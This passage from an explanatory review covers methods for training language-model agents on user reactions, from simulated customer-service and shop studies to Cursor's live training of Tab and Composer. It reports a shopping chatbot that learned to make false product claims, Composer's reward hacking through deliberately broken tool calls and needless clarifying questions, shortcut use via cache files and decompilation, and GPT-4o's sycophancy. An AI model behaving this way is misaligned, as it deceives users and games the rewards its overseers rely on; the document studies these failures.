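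The agent attempts each customer-service task several times with a simulated user. At the end of an attempt, a program checks the final state, such as whether the booking database is correct, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The comparison method uses only this outcome, so every segment in an attempt gets the same credit. FACA adds a score for each reaction. If the user confirms something, ends the conversation satisfied or supplies information that the agent asked for, the segment before it gets +1. If the user asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes their mind, it gets −1. Vague replies count as 0. The credit for segment $q$ of attempt $k$ is

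$$A_{k,q} = \frac{R_k - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R} + 0.5 \cdot \frac{f_{k,q} - \bar{f}_q}{\sigma_{f,q}}$$

$R_k$ is the outcome and $f_{k,q}$ is the score for the reaction. The formula compares outcomes across all attempts at the task, and reactions at the same point in the conversation across all attempts.

Suppose two of four attempts succeed, so each success gets an outcome credit of +1 and each failure gets −1. After the second segment, the user in one of the successful attempts challenges the agent's proposal, while the other three users confirm theirs. The challenged segment gets 1 − 0.87 = 0.13, so the agent learns almost nothing from it although the attempt succeeded. The second segment of the other success gets 1 + 0.29 = 1.29. If all attempts at a task succeed or all fail, the outcomes provide no signal, but the users' reactions may still differ. Across training, all attempts in a group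 had the same outcome in 39% of groups with the smaller of two models and 31% with the larger.

On nine sets of customer-service tasks, the average success rate was 40.6% for the smaller model and 52.7% for the larger one, up from 34.7% and 42.5% with training on outcomes alone. Most of the gain came from the two sets of Telecom tasks, in which the agent helps people repair their phone service. Averaged over the other seven sets, the gain was 2.7 points for the smaller model and only 0.4 for the larger.

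In Telecom, users follow the agent's instructions, much like the players in CerealBar, and carry out some of the steps on their own devices, so their next message often reports whether the instruction worked. A customer who wants to change a flight can't see whether the agent has updated the database correctly, so their reply reveals less. The researchers think this difference probably explains the pattern, and it fits their figures, but they did not vary how much users could observe.

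They checked whether the content and timing of the reactions mattered. In single runs with the smaller model, FACA averaged 39.4%, compared with 34.7% for outcomes alone. Moving each reaction to a neighbouring segment lowered the average to 33.9%, assigning praise and blame at random lowered it to 32.7%, and reversing praise and blame lowered it to 15.1%.

FACA, however, gets the user's reaction from a private label, such as "confirm" or "change-mind", that the simulator attaches to every message, rather than from the words themselves. The results therefore show how much a reaction can help when the developers already know what it means. Real users don't label their messages, so a system would first have to interpret them, as ReSpect does.

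Real conversations also make it harder to find the right segment. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) points out that a message may revise work from several turns earlier, and that later work can overwrite earlier changes. If a user says "the date on page one is still wrong" after the agent has reformatted page three, FACA would penalize the reformatting. It would also penalize the agent when users simply change their minds.

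### Replies in ordinary chats

Liu, Zhang and Choi studied two large collections of real conversations in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). WildChat comes from people who used a free chatbot for everyday tasks, and LMSYS from a site where people compare chatbots. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, distinguishing praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for something that was missing. In later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback, and most of it was negative.

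Identifying feedback automatically was difficult. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the right category for 49% of the messages, counting "no feedback" as a category. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained feedback. ReSpect's labels were much more reliable, but its users were all playing the same game.

Praise was also a doubtful signal. In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Users often praised the chatbot for answering an inappropriate request instead of refusing it, and in LMSYS many used praise to encourage it to go further. Users can also thank a chatbot just to be polite. Training only on well-received actions worked best for ReSpect, but on a public chatbot it could teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

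Liu and colleagues therefore focused on negative feedback and tested whether its content helps. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests where users had complained about the original answer. They gave it only the request for one set of answers, and included the original answer and the complaint for another. They then trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers. The table gives the results with WildChat data on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones. A language model graded the answers on both.

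| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as good and bad labels (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

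Using the complaints gave the best results on the short questions, but on the long ones it did clearly worse than ignoring them, and Vicuna ended up below its starting point. With LMSYS data, using the complaints again hurt both models on WildBench and helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench. Much of the improvement in the table comes from imitating a better model, which works just as well with random requests.

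Another comparison suggests why the complaints did harm. A reward model scored pairs of new answers, one written using the complaint and one without it. In LMSYS, the answer that used the complaint scored higher just 19% of the time when the reward model was given only the original request, and 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint. Many complaints contain wishes that were not part of the request. If someone asks for a plot and then writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", labelling axes is probably a good habit for the model to learn, but if they ask for the plot in green, the next user won't want that. Liu and colleagues suspect that training on such wishes makes models follow clear instructions less closely, and these make up most of WildBench.

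### Separating corrections from new wishes

SLIFT, the method in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, is meant to separate what every user would want from what this user happened to want. A language model splits each message into parts and compares each part with the original task. A part is a "Fix" if every valid answer would have to satisfy it, such as correcting a factual error. It is a "Spec" if it chooses among valid answers, such as asking for a kitchen analogy. Anything else, such as an unrelated request for a poem, is "Null". In real feedback, one of the two models tested classified 19% of the parts as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. By this count, only about a fifth of what users write should change the model's default behavior.

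SLIFT trains two small sets of additional weights and leaves the underlying model unchanged. One set, the Generalist, learns from the Fix parts much as OpenClaw-RL learns from hints. A further term in its training keeps it close to the model's original behaviour. The other set, the Specialist, takes the request and the Generalist's answer and either keeps the answer or suggests a refinement. It learns this from the Spec parts, but receives no user feedback when making this choice.

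With simulated feedback, SLIFT raised the average score on the MemoryBench benchmark from 49.2 to 55.9 for one model and from 49.8 to 53.2 for the other. A comparison method that trained on each message without dividing it into parts scored 49.6 and 48.7.

The researchers also trained on 15,000 pieces of real feedback from WildChat. The second model gained 3.8 points on a test of following instructions and 2.5 points on a test of open-ended answers, while its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. A reward model also scored its answers to new requests from the same source against the original chatbot answers, and its win rate rose by only about one point. Live users did not evaluate any of these answers.

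Separating the parts accounted for some of the gain. When the Generalist learned from both Fix and Spec parts, the second model's score on following instructions fell from 69.7 to 67.6, about the same as when the researchers discarded the Spec parts. The Specialist also needed examples in which the right decision was to leave an answer alone, and without them the score fell to 57.6.

The feedback itself probably explains part of the difference between the results with simulated and real feedback. Another language model judged whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, identified a problem and was specific enough to act on. It rated the feedback fully usable for 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones. Adjusting for the kinds of task in each collection narrowed the gap only slightly, to 96.7% and 54.0%. OpenClaw-RL and FACA may therefore gain considerably less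 with real users than they did with simulated ones.

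## A simulated year of learning from polite users

ReSpect went through six rounds with live players, but a system in daily use could go through hundreds with nobody checking what it learns. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated this with small language models that train every night on their own work from that day. The study is a preprint by a single author, and software plays all of its users. It has 127 runs, most lasting 14 days and a few lasting a full year. Most use a model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of ReSpect's, because Kongsilp is interested in models that could learn on a phone or laptop.

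### A day's work and a night's training

In most of the runs, the model works in WebShop, a simulated online shop. It gets a request, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and has 15 steps to search, browse and buy. The shop then gives a reward between 0 and 1 for how well the purchase fits the request. Kongsilp calls anything below 0.5 a failure.

Each day is one round:

1. The model works through 30 tasks, and the simulated user reacts to each attempt.
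2. A judge decides which attempts become lessons. After a rejected attempt, the model tries again with a hint. If the judge accepts the second attempt, it becomes a lesson, and the model also learns to prefer it to the first.
3. At night, the model learns to imitate the new lessons and some recent ones. Training changes only a small set of additional weights.
4. The next morning, the model takes an exam of 50 tasks that it never practises. The score is its average reward, multiplied by 100.

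The first experiment compared four judges with a model that did not learn. Each condition had five runs, but one self-judgment run crashed.

| Judge | What it uses | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's reward | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The type of reaction the simulator chose, so it never misreads one | 41.6 |
| Self-judgment | The model's own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
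| Self-judgment with the user's words | The same, and what the user said | 23.1 |
| None (no learning) | Nothing | 14.2 |

Self-judgment worked at first. After a week, the two versions averaged 55 and 45, compared with 62 with the true outcome, but by day 14 all nine runs had declined. Kongsilp then had five models use the user's words to judge themselves for a year. Their average score reached 52 around day 6. By day 14 it had dropped to 15, no better than before training, and after a year it was 5. A single run with the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 for almost the whole year. Three alternative designs for the additional weights, including two that froze earlier learning, did not prevent the decline.

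The stated verdict produced at most seven lessons per run in two weeks, all from successes, because this user said "perfect" only after a fully correct purchase. Three of the five runs still reached 54 to 61, so a few good examples can be enough.

Training needs so few examples because the task requires little learning. Before training, the model bought something in 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps in the rest. After 14 days with the true outcome as feedback, it bought something in 99%. The average score of a purchase fell from 67 to 63. Multiplying the purchase rate by this score gives about 13 before training and 62 after, so the whole gain came from completing more purchases. In the runs that "collapsed", with scores of 3 or below, the model had mostly stopped buying. These experiments therefore show how feedback can build or destroy one simple habit, but they provide little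 evidence about subtler skills, such as choosing the better of two products.

### Thanks for trying

As an alternative to self-judgment, Kongsilp uses a separate model, the reader, to score the user's reaction. The reader receives the request, what the user did next and what they said, but not the attempt. It stays frozen throughout a run, so the learning model can't influence it. It scores a reaction 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (one part wrong) or 0 (wrong), or marks it unclear. Scores of 100 and 80 produce lessons, scores of 20 and 0 lead to a second attempt, and unclear reactions have no effect.

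The first version learned from the satisfaction labels in one collection of real chats. With the same plain-spoken user, its five runs averaged 39.7 on day 14, while new runs of self-judgment with the user's words averaged 16.1. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

For the second version, a larger model labelled reactions from six collections of conversations and wrote extra examples of difficult ones, such as sarcasm. Kongsilp also made the user more lifelike. A program now picks the user's behaviour based on the outcome and a personality, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash puts it into words. If the model has bought nothing, the user usually gives up (50%), repeats the request (30%) or says nothing (20%).

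Two of the five runs with this reader reached 55 and 57 by day 14. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each of those three had learned from at least one, and at most three, conversations in which the user gave up politely. In one such conversation, the model failed to buy the loafers, and the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader scored the conversation 100, with a confidence of 0.92.

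So few mistakes could do so much damage partly because runs with a reader had little else to learn from, with at most six lessons on the first night. Each step of a lesson also counted separately in this experiment, so a failed attempt that used all 15 steps weighed as much as four or five successful ones, which take three or four steps each. Once a model stops buying, more users politely give up the next day, and some of these failures become new lessons. In the three collapsed runs, 96–100% of lessons were failures. When Kongsilp gave every lesson equal weight and trained only after five new lessons, two of five runs still collapsed.

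### Two questions instead of one

The third version first asks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm, reluctant acceptance and silence don't count. Only if the verdict is clear does the reader give a score. The table shows how the versions treat some typical reactions. (The last two columns follow the guides used to label their training data.)

| Reaction | First version | Second version | Third version |
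|---|---|---|---|
| "Perfect, exactly what I needed" | Lesson | Lesson | Lesson |
| "Ok, that works" | Lesson | Lesson at half weight | Lesson at half weight |
| "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" | Lesson | Often a lesson | Ignored |
| "I guess that'll do" | Lesson | Ignored | Ignored |
| "I said size 9" | Second attempt | Second attempt | Second attempt |

Kongsilp tested the second and third versions on 589 recorded give-ups and polite complaints. The second version mistook 15.8% of them for approval, and the third only 1.0%. But the third version also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Its error rate on complaints and give-ups would probably be higher than 1.0% with other users, because Kongsilp designed it after seeing the second version fail. The third version's labelling guide even contains a give-up almost identical to the one about the loafers.

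By a rough calculation, a model that buys something in 19% of its 30 first-night tasks ends about 24 without a purchase, and the user gives up, politely or bluntly, on about 12 of those. If the reader accepts 15.8% of these give-ups, the model gets about two false lessons. At 1.0%, the model gets a false lesson on about one first night in nine, so the chance that at least one of five runs gets one is nearly even. In the experiment, one of the five runs with the third version learned from a give-up on the first night, and that run fell to 0.

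The other four were at 53–60 on day 14, close to the 63 for the true outcome. Kongsilp then extended the runs to 60 days. The four fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, while the runs with the true outcome stayed at about 62. Yet only 2–10% of the reader's lessons over the whole period were failures.

Nobody knows why these runs faded. They had about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or more in runs that learned from the true outcome. Kongsilp doubts that scarcity alone explains it, because runs with the first reader had even fewer lessons and kept their gains. But those runs ended on day 14, before these runs began to fade. Scarcity also leads to repetition, because each night's training reuses the latest 40 to 50 lessons. At two lessons a day, the model trains on the same lesson for about three weeks, compared with about two days at 20 a day. The model may therefore have overfitted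 to a few purchases.

The second attempts may also explain part of the true outcome's advantage, including its advantage over self-judgment. Every judge except the true outcome used them, and they also trained the model to prefer one attempt to another. Kongsilp suggests limiting the true outcome to two lessons a day, which would test the effect of scarcity. Testing the effect of the second attempts would require adding them to the true outcome or removing them from the other judges.

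### The share of failures among the lessons

Across 97 of the 14-day shop runs, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly reversed rankings. Without the runs that used the true outcome, it was −0.61. Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has stopped buying produces almost only failures to learn from. The share of failures also explains little about the runs that used self-judgment, where failures made up 17–47% of the lessons but runs with fewer failures did not clearly score higher.

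The first night is a better test because all runs start at about the same level. Kongsilp compared 20 runs with a reader. Seven of them learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those seven ended at 0 to 3. None of the other 13 ended that low. For a system in use, this suggests checking the earliest lessons by hand or mixing them with examples known to be correct, since a false lesson has the most influence when there are few other lessons.

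### Customers who cannot see the result

The shop's user always knew what the model had bought. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the customer, played by Gemini 3 Flash, can't see the database where the agent changes bookings and orders. A program checks the database's final state. The agents practised on airline and retail tasks for 30 days, with three runs per condition. Their exams also included telecom tasks, which they never practised. The table gives the percentage of exam tasks completed on the first and last day.

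| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Lessons that were real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 | 100% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, reader | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 | 20% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 | 100% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, reader | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 | 20% |

In four out of five of the reader's lessons, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer thanked it, and the reader gave a score of 100 with a confidence of 0.99.

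The larger model almost stopped completing airline tasks, while the smaller one did as well as before. Kongsilp attributes the difference to the smaller model having learned little, but it had nearly as many lessons a day (2.4 compared with 2.6) and the same share of failures. So bad lessons don't always lead to collapse, and three runs per condition are too few to show when they do. Correct lessons, taken from the true outcome, also made the agents worse at telecom tasks, with scores falling in all six runs. About three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where the agents succeeded most often.

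In the shop, the user knew the purchase had failed, but the reader misread courtesy as approval. A better reader removed most of these mistakes. In customer service, the customer wrongly believed the task was done, and the reader correctly identified that belief. Even a perfect reader would have accepted the lesson, because the outcome affects the customer's words only through what the customer notices. Comparing customers can expose hostile ones, but it would not help if all of them missed the same errors.

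The agent's low success rate makes the problem worse. In a test before training, the reader found approval after 50% of completed retail tasks and 6% of failed ones. Even with that difference, an agent that completes only 10 tasks in 100 gets five good lessons and about five bad ones. If it gets worse and completes only three, about four in five lessons are bad. With airline tasks, the reader found approval after 6% of completed tasks and 30% of failed ones, so approval was a sign of failure. Some of these tasks require the agent to refuse a request, and a customer probably gives warmer thanks for a refund that breaks the rules than for a correct refusal.

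### Real customers

Real people are less polite than simulated ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in an earlier version of the customer-service test. Polite expressions appeared in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49.0% when OpenAI's GPT-4o played the part. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap on retail tasks, with 19.9% for people and 39.2% for simulated customers. On an index of how closely simulated customers resemble people, Gemini 3 Flash scored 62.4, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

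A reader would therefore probably see fewer polite thanks for failed attempts than in Kongsilp's shop. But Zhou and colleagues also found that 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Short replies may often be too unclear to learn from, which would make lessons even scarcer.

Being less polite would not help customers judge a result they cannot see. When the program scored a conversation as a failure, the people in the study considered it successful 70.6% of the time. The program's scoring has known errors, so some of those people may have been right, and the figure doesn't measure how often customers are mistaken.

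### Waiting for the outcome

If users cannot judge the result yet, developers can ask them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot that had access to product features hidden from the customer. They trained one version on ratings that a simulated customer gave right after the conversation. It learned to please customers with false claims, for example that a television had 8K resolution. They trained another version on ratings given after the simulated customer learned how the purchase would probably turn out.

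Two hundred people then shopped with the two versions. They rated the first version 3.74 out of 5 right after the conversation, but 2.65 once they learned whether the product met their requirements. The second version's ratings hardly changed, from 3.69 to 3.71. Regret was 64% with the first version and 23% with the second. The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who looked only at those would have seen no reason to prefer the second, honest version.

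The method needs to predict the outcome without relying on the chatbot's own claims. Kongsilp proposes learning from what users do afterwards, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking. A customer who politely gave up would then count as no purchase, and some errors that the customer could not see at first would show up later. The signal would be delayed, and Kongsilp has not tested whether it would sustain learning for longer than the reader did.

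## A code editor trained on what programmers keep

Kongsilp proposes learning from what users do after a conversation. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, already trains two of them on what programmers do with the models' output. Tab suggests the next edit while someone types, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole requests. The company reported all the results for both models. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

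### When a suggestion is worth showing

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. It either shows a suggestion, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key, or shows nothing. Tab has to learn when to show nothing, because wrong suggestions are distracting and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the programmer will do next.

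Shomil Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, so showing it is better than showing nothing. At 10%, the average is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. For any threshold $\tau$, a reward of $1-\tau$ for acceptance and $-\tau$ for rejection similarly gives an expected reward of $p - \tau$. For a threshold of 15%, the rewards would be 0.85 and −0.15.

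Without a penalty for rejections, training would give the model no reason to withhold a suggestion. If the developers rewarded the acceptance rate alone, the model could earn the most reward by suggesting only code that is almost certain to be accepted, such as a closing bracket. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

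GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, had a separate filter for this purpose. Jain cites a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that a small model used 11 features to score each situation, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jain's best guess is that the score predicted whether the user would accept the suggestion. A filter can only hide poor suggestions, whereas training the model itself can also improve them.

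When Tab shows nothing, the log contains no evidence of whether the user would have accepted a suggestion. The model therefore needs some randomness in its choices, or it could stop making a useful kind of suggestion and never get the data to correct that mistake.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

Cursor trains Tab with the basic policy-gradient update, which assumes that the outputs it learns from came from the current model. Releasing a new version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab receives 25 to 33 million requests in that time, although not all of them lead to a suggestion. By comparison, Kojima and colleagues' entire main study had about 27,000 instructions.

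The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes for the same amount of use, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit was fewer interruptions. If users had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, for example, rejections would have fallen from 700 to 487 for every 1,000 suggestions the old model showed.

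Holding back suggestions could explain most of the higher rate, but probably not all of it. If users would have rejected every one of the 21% of suggestions that were removed, the acceptance rate would rise by about 27%. Real filters also remove some suggestions that users would have accepted, so the remaining ones probably improved as well. Jain does not give the acceptance rates themselves or the number of users, or separate the effect of live training from other differences between the two models.

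RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an outside attempt to reproduce the method. The team modified an open-source plugin to record a rejection if the user made other edits or did not press Tab within ten seconds. But they did not have enough users, so a language model graded the suggestions from 0 to 10. Training raised a small model's average grade from 4.5 to 6.9, but the experiment did not test Cursor's figures or the use of real acceptances.

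### A new Composer every five hours

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that Cursor added live training because a simulation can reproduce a computer fairly well, but the person who directs the agent and reacts to its work is much harder to simulate.

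Each cycle has four steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer, over billions of tokens of interactions.
2. Cursor converts these responses into rewards and updates all of the model's weights.
3. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineering work.
4. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version to users.

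The whole cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the version in training or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues explain that the rewards are noisy and require large batches even with fresh data. With older data, training is also more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Suppose an early version of Composer explained its changes too briefly, and users responded better to longer explanations. Training repeatedly on those interactions would keep lengthening the explanations, because the old data contains no reactions to overly long ones.

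The inverse propensity weight is a poor substitute for fresh data when outputs are long. If a new model makes each token of a 1,000-token response 1% more probable, the weight of the whole response is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000. Capping the weight would prevent such large values but distort the training.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions at the same time. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Because the versions ran at the same time, users' growing experience can't explain these differences.

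The gains are hard to interpret without the starting values, the number of users or the margin of error. If 10% of users originally sent a dissatisfied message and the change is relative, the new share would be about 9.7%, or three fewer users in every thousand. The measures also closely resemble the user responses that Composer trains on, so they show that training changed how users responded but don't independently establish that the code was better. The shorter response time may itself have made some users more satisfied.

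### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking in Composer. In both, a gap in the reward let the model avoid being penalised for bad work. The gaps accidentally gave Composer options similar to one that Tab's developers created deliberately. They gave Tab's model an option worth zero so that it would hold back suggestions that were likely to fail.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded training examples with an invalid tool call, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided the negative reward.

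Training can encourage broken calls even though they are discarded and have no direct effect on the model. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, and real attempts at a hard task succeed 20% of the time. Their average reward is −0.6, so training makes them less probable. Because the probabilities of all options must add up to one, broken calls become more probable. With these rewards, training favors broken calls over real attempts whenever real attempts succeed less than 50% of the time.

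Cursor corrected this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call is penalized as heavily as a failure, a real attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success. If the penalty is only half as large, a broken call is still the better choice when a real attempt's chance of success is below 25%.

In the second case, Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This was harder to correct because asking is sometimes right. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, and a reply that asks a question contains no edit. Because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it. Jackson and colleagues don't describe the new formula.

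Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, so a fixed penalty for every response without an edit would not work. One possible solution is to give the question credit for the edit that follows, minus a small penalty for the interruption. Suppose that penalty is 0.2. A question that raises the chance of a successful edit from 50% to 90% increases the expected reward from 0 to 0.8, so it is worth asking. A question that raises the chance from 90% to 95% adds only 0.1 and is not worth the interruption. Under the faulty reward, the agent could get a higher reward by asking a question even if the answer was useless, because asking postponed a risky edit.

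The right penalty also depends on the user. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk about Cursor's training, Robinson (2026) says that it is hard to balance asking the user to clarify against trusting what they wrote, and that people's preferences differ. Cursor now has tests for this behaviour.

### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects and converts the data. But they argue that reward hacking is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users need their work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack in effect alerts Cursor to a flaw in its system.

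This is plausible for failures that users notice. A programmer whose request ends in a broken tool call will probably complain or ask again, and a separate measure of dissatisfaction can pick that up even if the reward does not. Jackson and colleagues also argue that raising the reward must produce a better model if the reward captures what users want. That is true by definition, but in both of their cases the reward did not capture it.

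Their examples provide only limited support for the claim. Monitoring caught the excess of clarifying questions, and the drop in edits would have been just as visible in a simulation. They don't explain how they discovered the broken tool calls. Cursor has also caught reward hacking in simulated training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled code to reconstruct a missing interface. Monitoring tools exposed both shortcuts without any users involved.

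Users are least likely to help catch a hack when they like the result. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot earned good ratings with false claims until customers learned how their purchases had turned out. A coding agent could also earn approval for a program that runs but contains a security hole. The published cases are ones Cursor caught, so they don't show how many it missed.

### What it means to keep code

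A programmer accepts a Tab suggestion quickly, usually before running the code. They may accept one that is nearly right because correcting it is quicker than typing, or reject a correct one because they have almost finished the line. Acceptance therefore reflects convenience as well as correctness. It also depends on the programmer's experience, since a beginner may accept an error that an expert would notice.

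Checking whether code is still there later is a stronger test. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* defines Cursor's "Keep Rate" as the share of an agent's proposed code changes that remain in the code after fixed intervals. The rate falls if users rewrite the code or have the agent fix it. Cursor also uses a language model to judge from users' replies whether they are satisfied. Moving on to the next feature counts as a good sign, and pasting in an error report counts as a bad one.

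However, code can survive because nobody has read it, and correct code can disappear because the plan changed. If a program has a hidden bug, the user will probably keep the code and move on to the next feature, so the work will score well on both measures. Naman Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, describes such measures as proxies. Cursor looks for consistent movement across several of them instead of optimising any single one. This helps it catch a hack that raises one measure at the expense of another, but not an error that none of them detects.

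CursorBench adds a check on correctness, but its reference solutions also come from code that programmers kept. Cursor takes code that its engineers committed, traces it to the request that produced it, and uses the pair as a test task. The engineers' code is probably a better standard than the average user's, but it can still contain errors they overlooked.

### Longer tasks and later reactions

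At the time of the Composer experiment, users typically responded within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for several hours between user responses. Feedback would then be rarer, but they think it would be clearer because users would judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

Longer tasks also make it harder to train on data from the current model. If a task takes six hours and a new version appears every five hours, Cursor will have replaced the model before the user responds to its work. Measuring whether code survives for a day would delay the reward by almost five cycles. Cursor would have to release new versions less often, train on older data or rely on earlier and less reliable signs of success.

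Credit assignment also gets harder because a single attempt by Composer 2.5 can span hundreds of thousands of tokens and include hundreds of tool calls. If one call names a tool that does not exist, the agent gets an error message and continues, so the mistake hardly affects the final reward. Cursor addressed this by inserting a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake. As in OpenClaw-RL, the model with the hint then serves as the teacher, but only for that turn.

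Hints work for mistakes that developers can recognise from the log. They help less when a user discards six hours of work, without explaining why, because the agent chose an unsuitable design in the first ten minutes. Robinson lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the ways Cursor finds weaknesses to address in later models, but a rating of the whole result would not show which decision was bad either.

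### Purchases and directions in a shopping agent

Customers often tell a shopping agent what they want changed. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) combined these requests with purchases, using logs from an agent on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. They first trained a model on sessions that ended in a purchase. The model ranked the available products and scored 1 if it put the purchased product first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third and so on, with a score of 0 below tenth place.

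They then trained it on directions in the customers' next messages, such as a complaint that the agent had ignored a requirement. A language model identified and explained each direction, and a copy of the shopping model that could see this information served as the teacher. The table shows the results on sessions held out of training. The language model that identified the directions also judged whether the new replies resolved the problem that the customer's next message had revealed.

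| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Problem resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.7% |
| Purchases | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Directions | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then directions | 42.1% | 60.2% |

The model learned which products to recommend mainly from purchases, and how to respond to what customers wanted mainly from directions. Neither signal helped much with the other skill, which is a good reason to combine them. Cursor also combines behaviour with users' replies, but its published results don't separate the effects of the two.

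Unlike Cursor, Zhang and colleagues did not test the trained model on live customers. In the training on purchases, a reply in an invalid format earned −1, so the model could not avoid a penalty by producing broken output, as Composer did with its tool calls. But nobody can tell from the log whether a customer would have preferred another product, so recommending a better product earns less than recommending the one they bought.

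One of the researchers' own examples raises doubts about the judged replies. A customer wanted only clothes that could arrive the same day, but the original agent listed sets that would arrive the next day. The trained model replied that it had filtered for same-day delivery, yet it recommended sets from two of the same brands. The judge counted the problem as resolved. The sets may have been different ones, but a customer wouldn't know whether they could arrive the same day until the order was delivered.

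## Chat assistants trained on thumbs and hearts

A thumbs-up or a heart in a chat shows only that the user liked the reply, whereas code that a programmer keeps has usually been of some use. People sometimes like replies that are false or bad for them, so rewarding approval can lead to sycophancy, in which a model flatters users or agrees with them when it should correct them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreement alone is not sycophantic, because sometimes the user is right.

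### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

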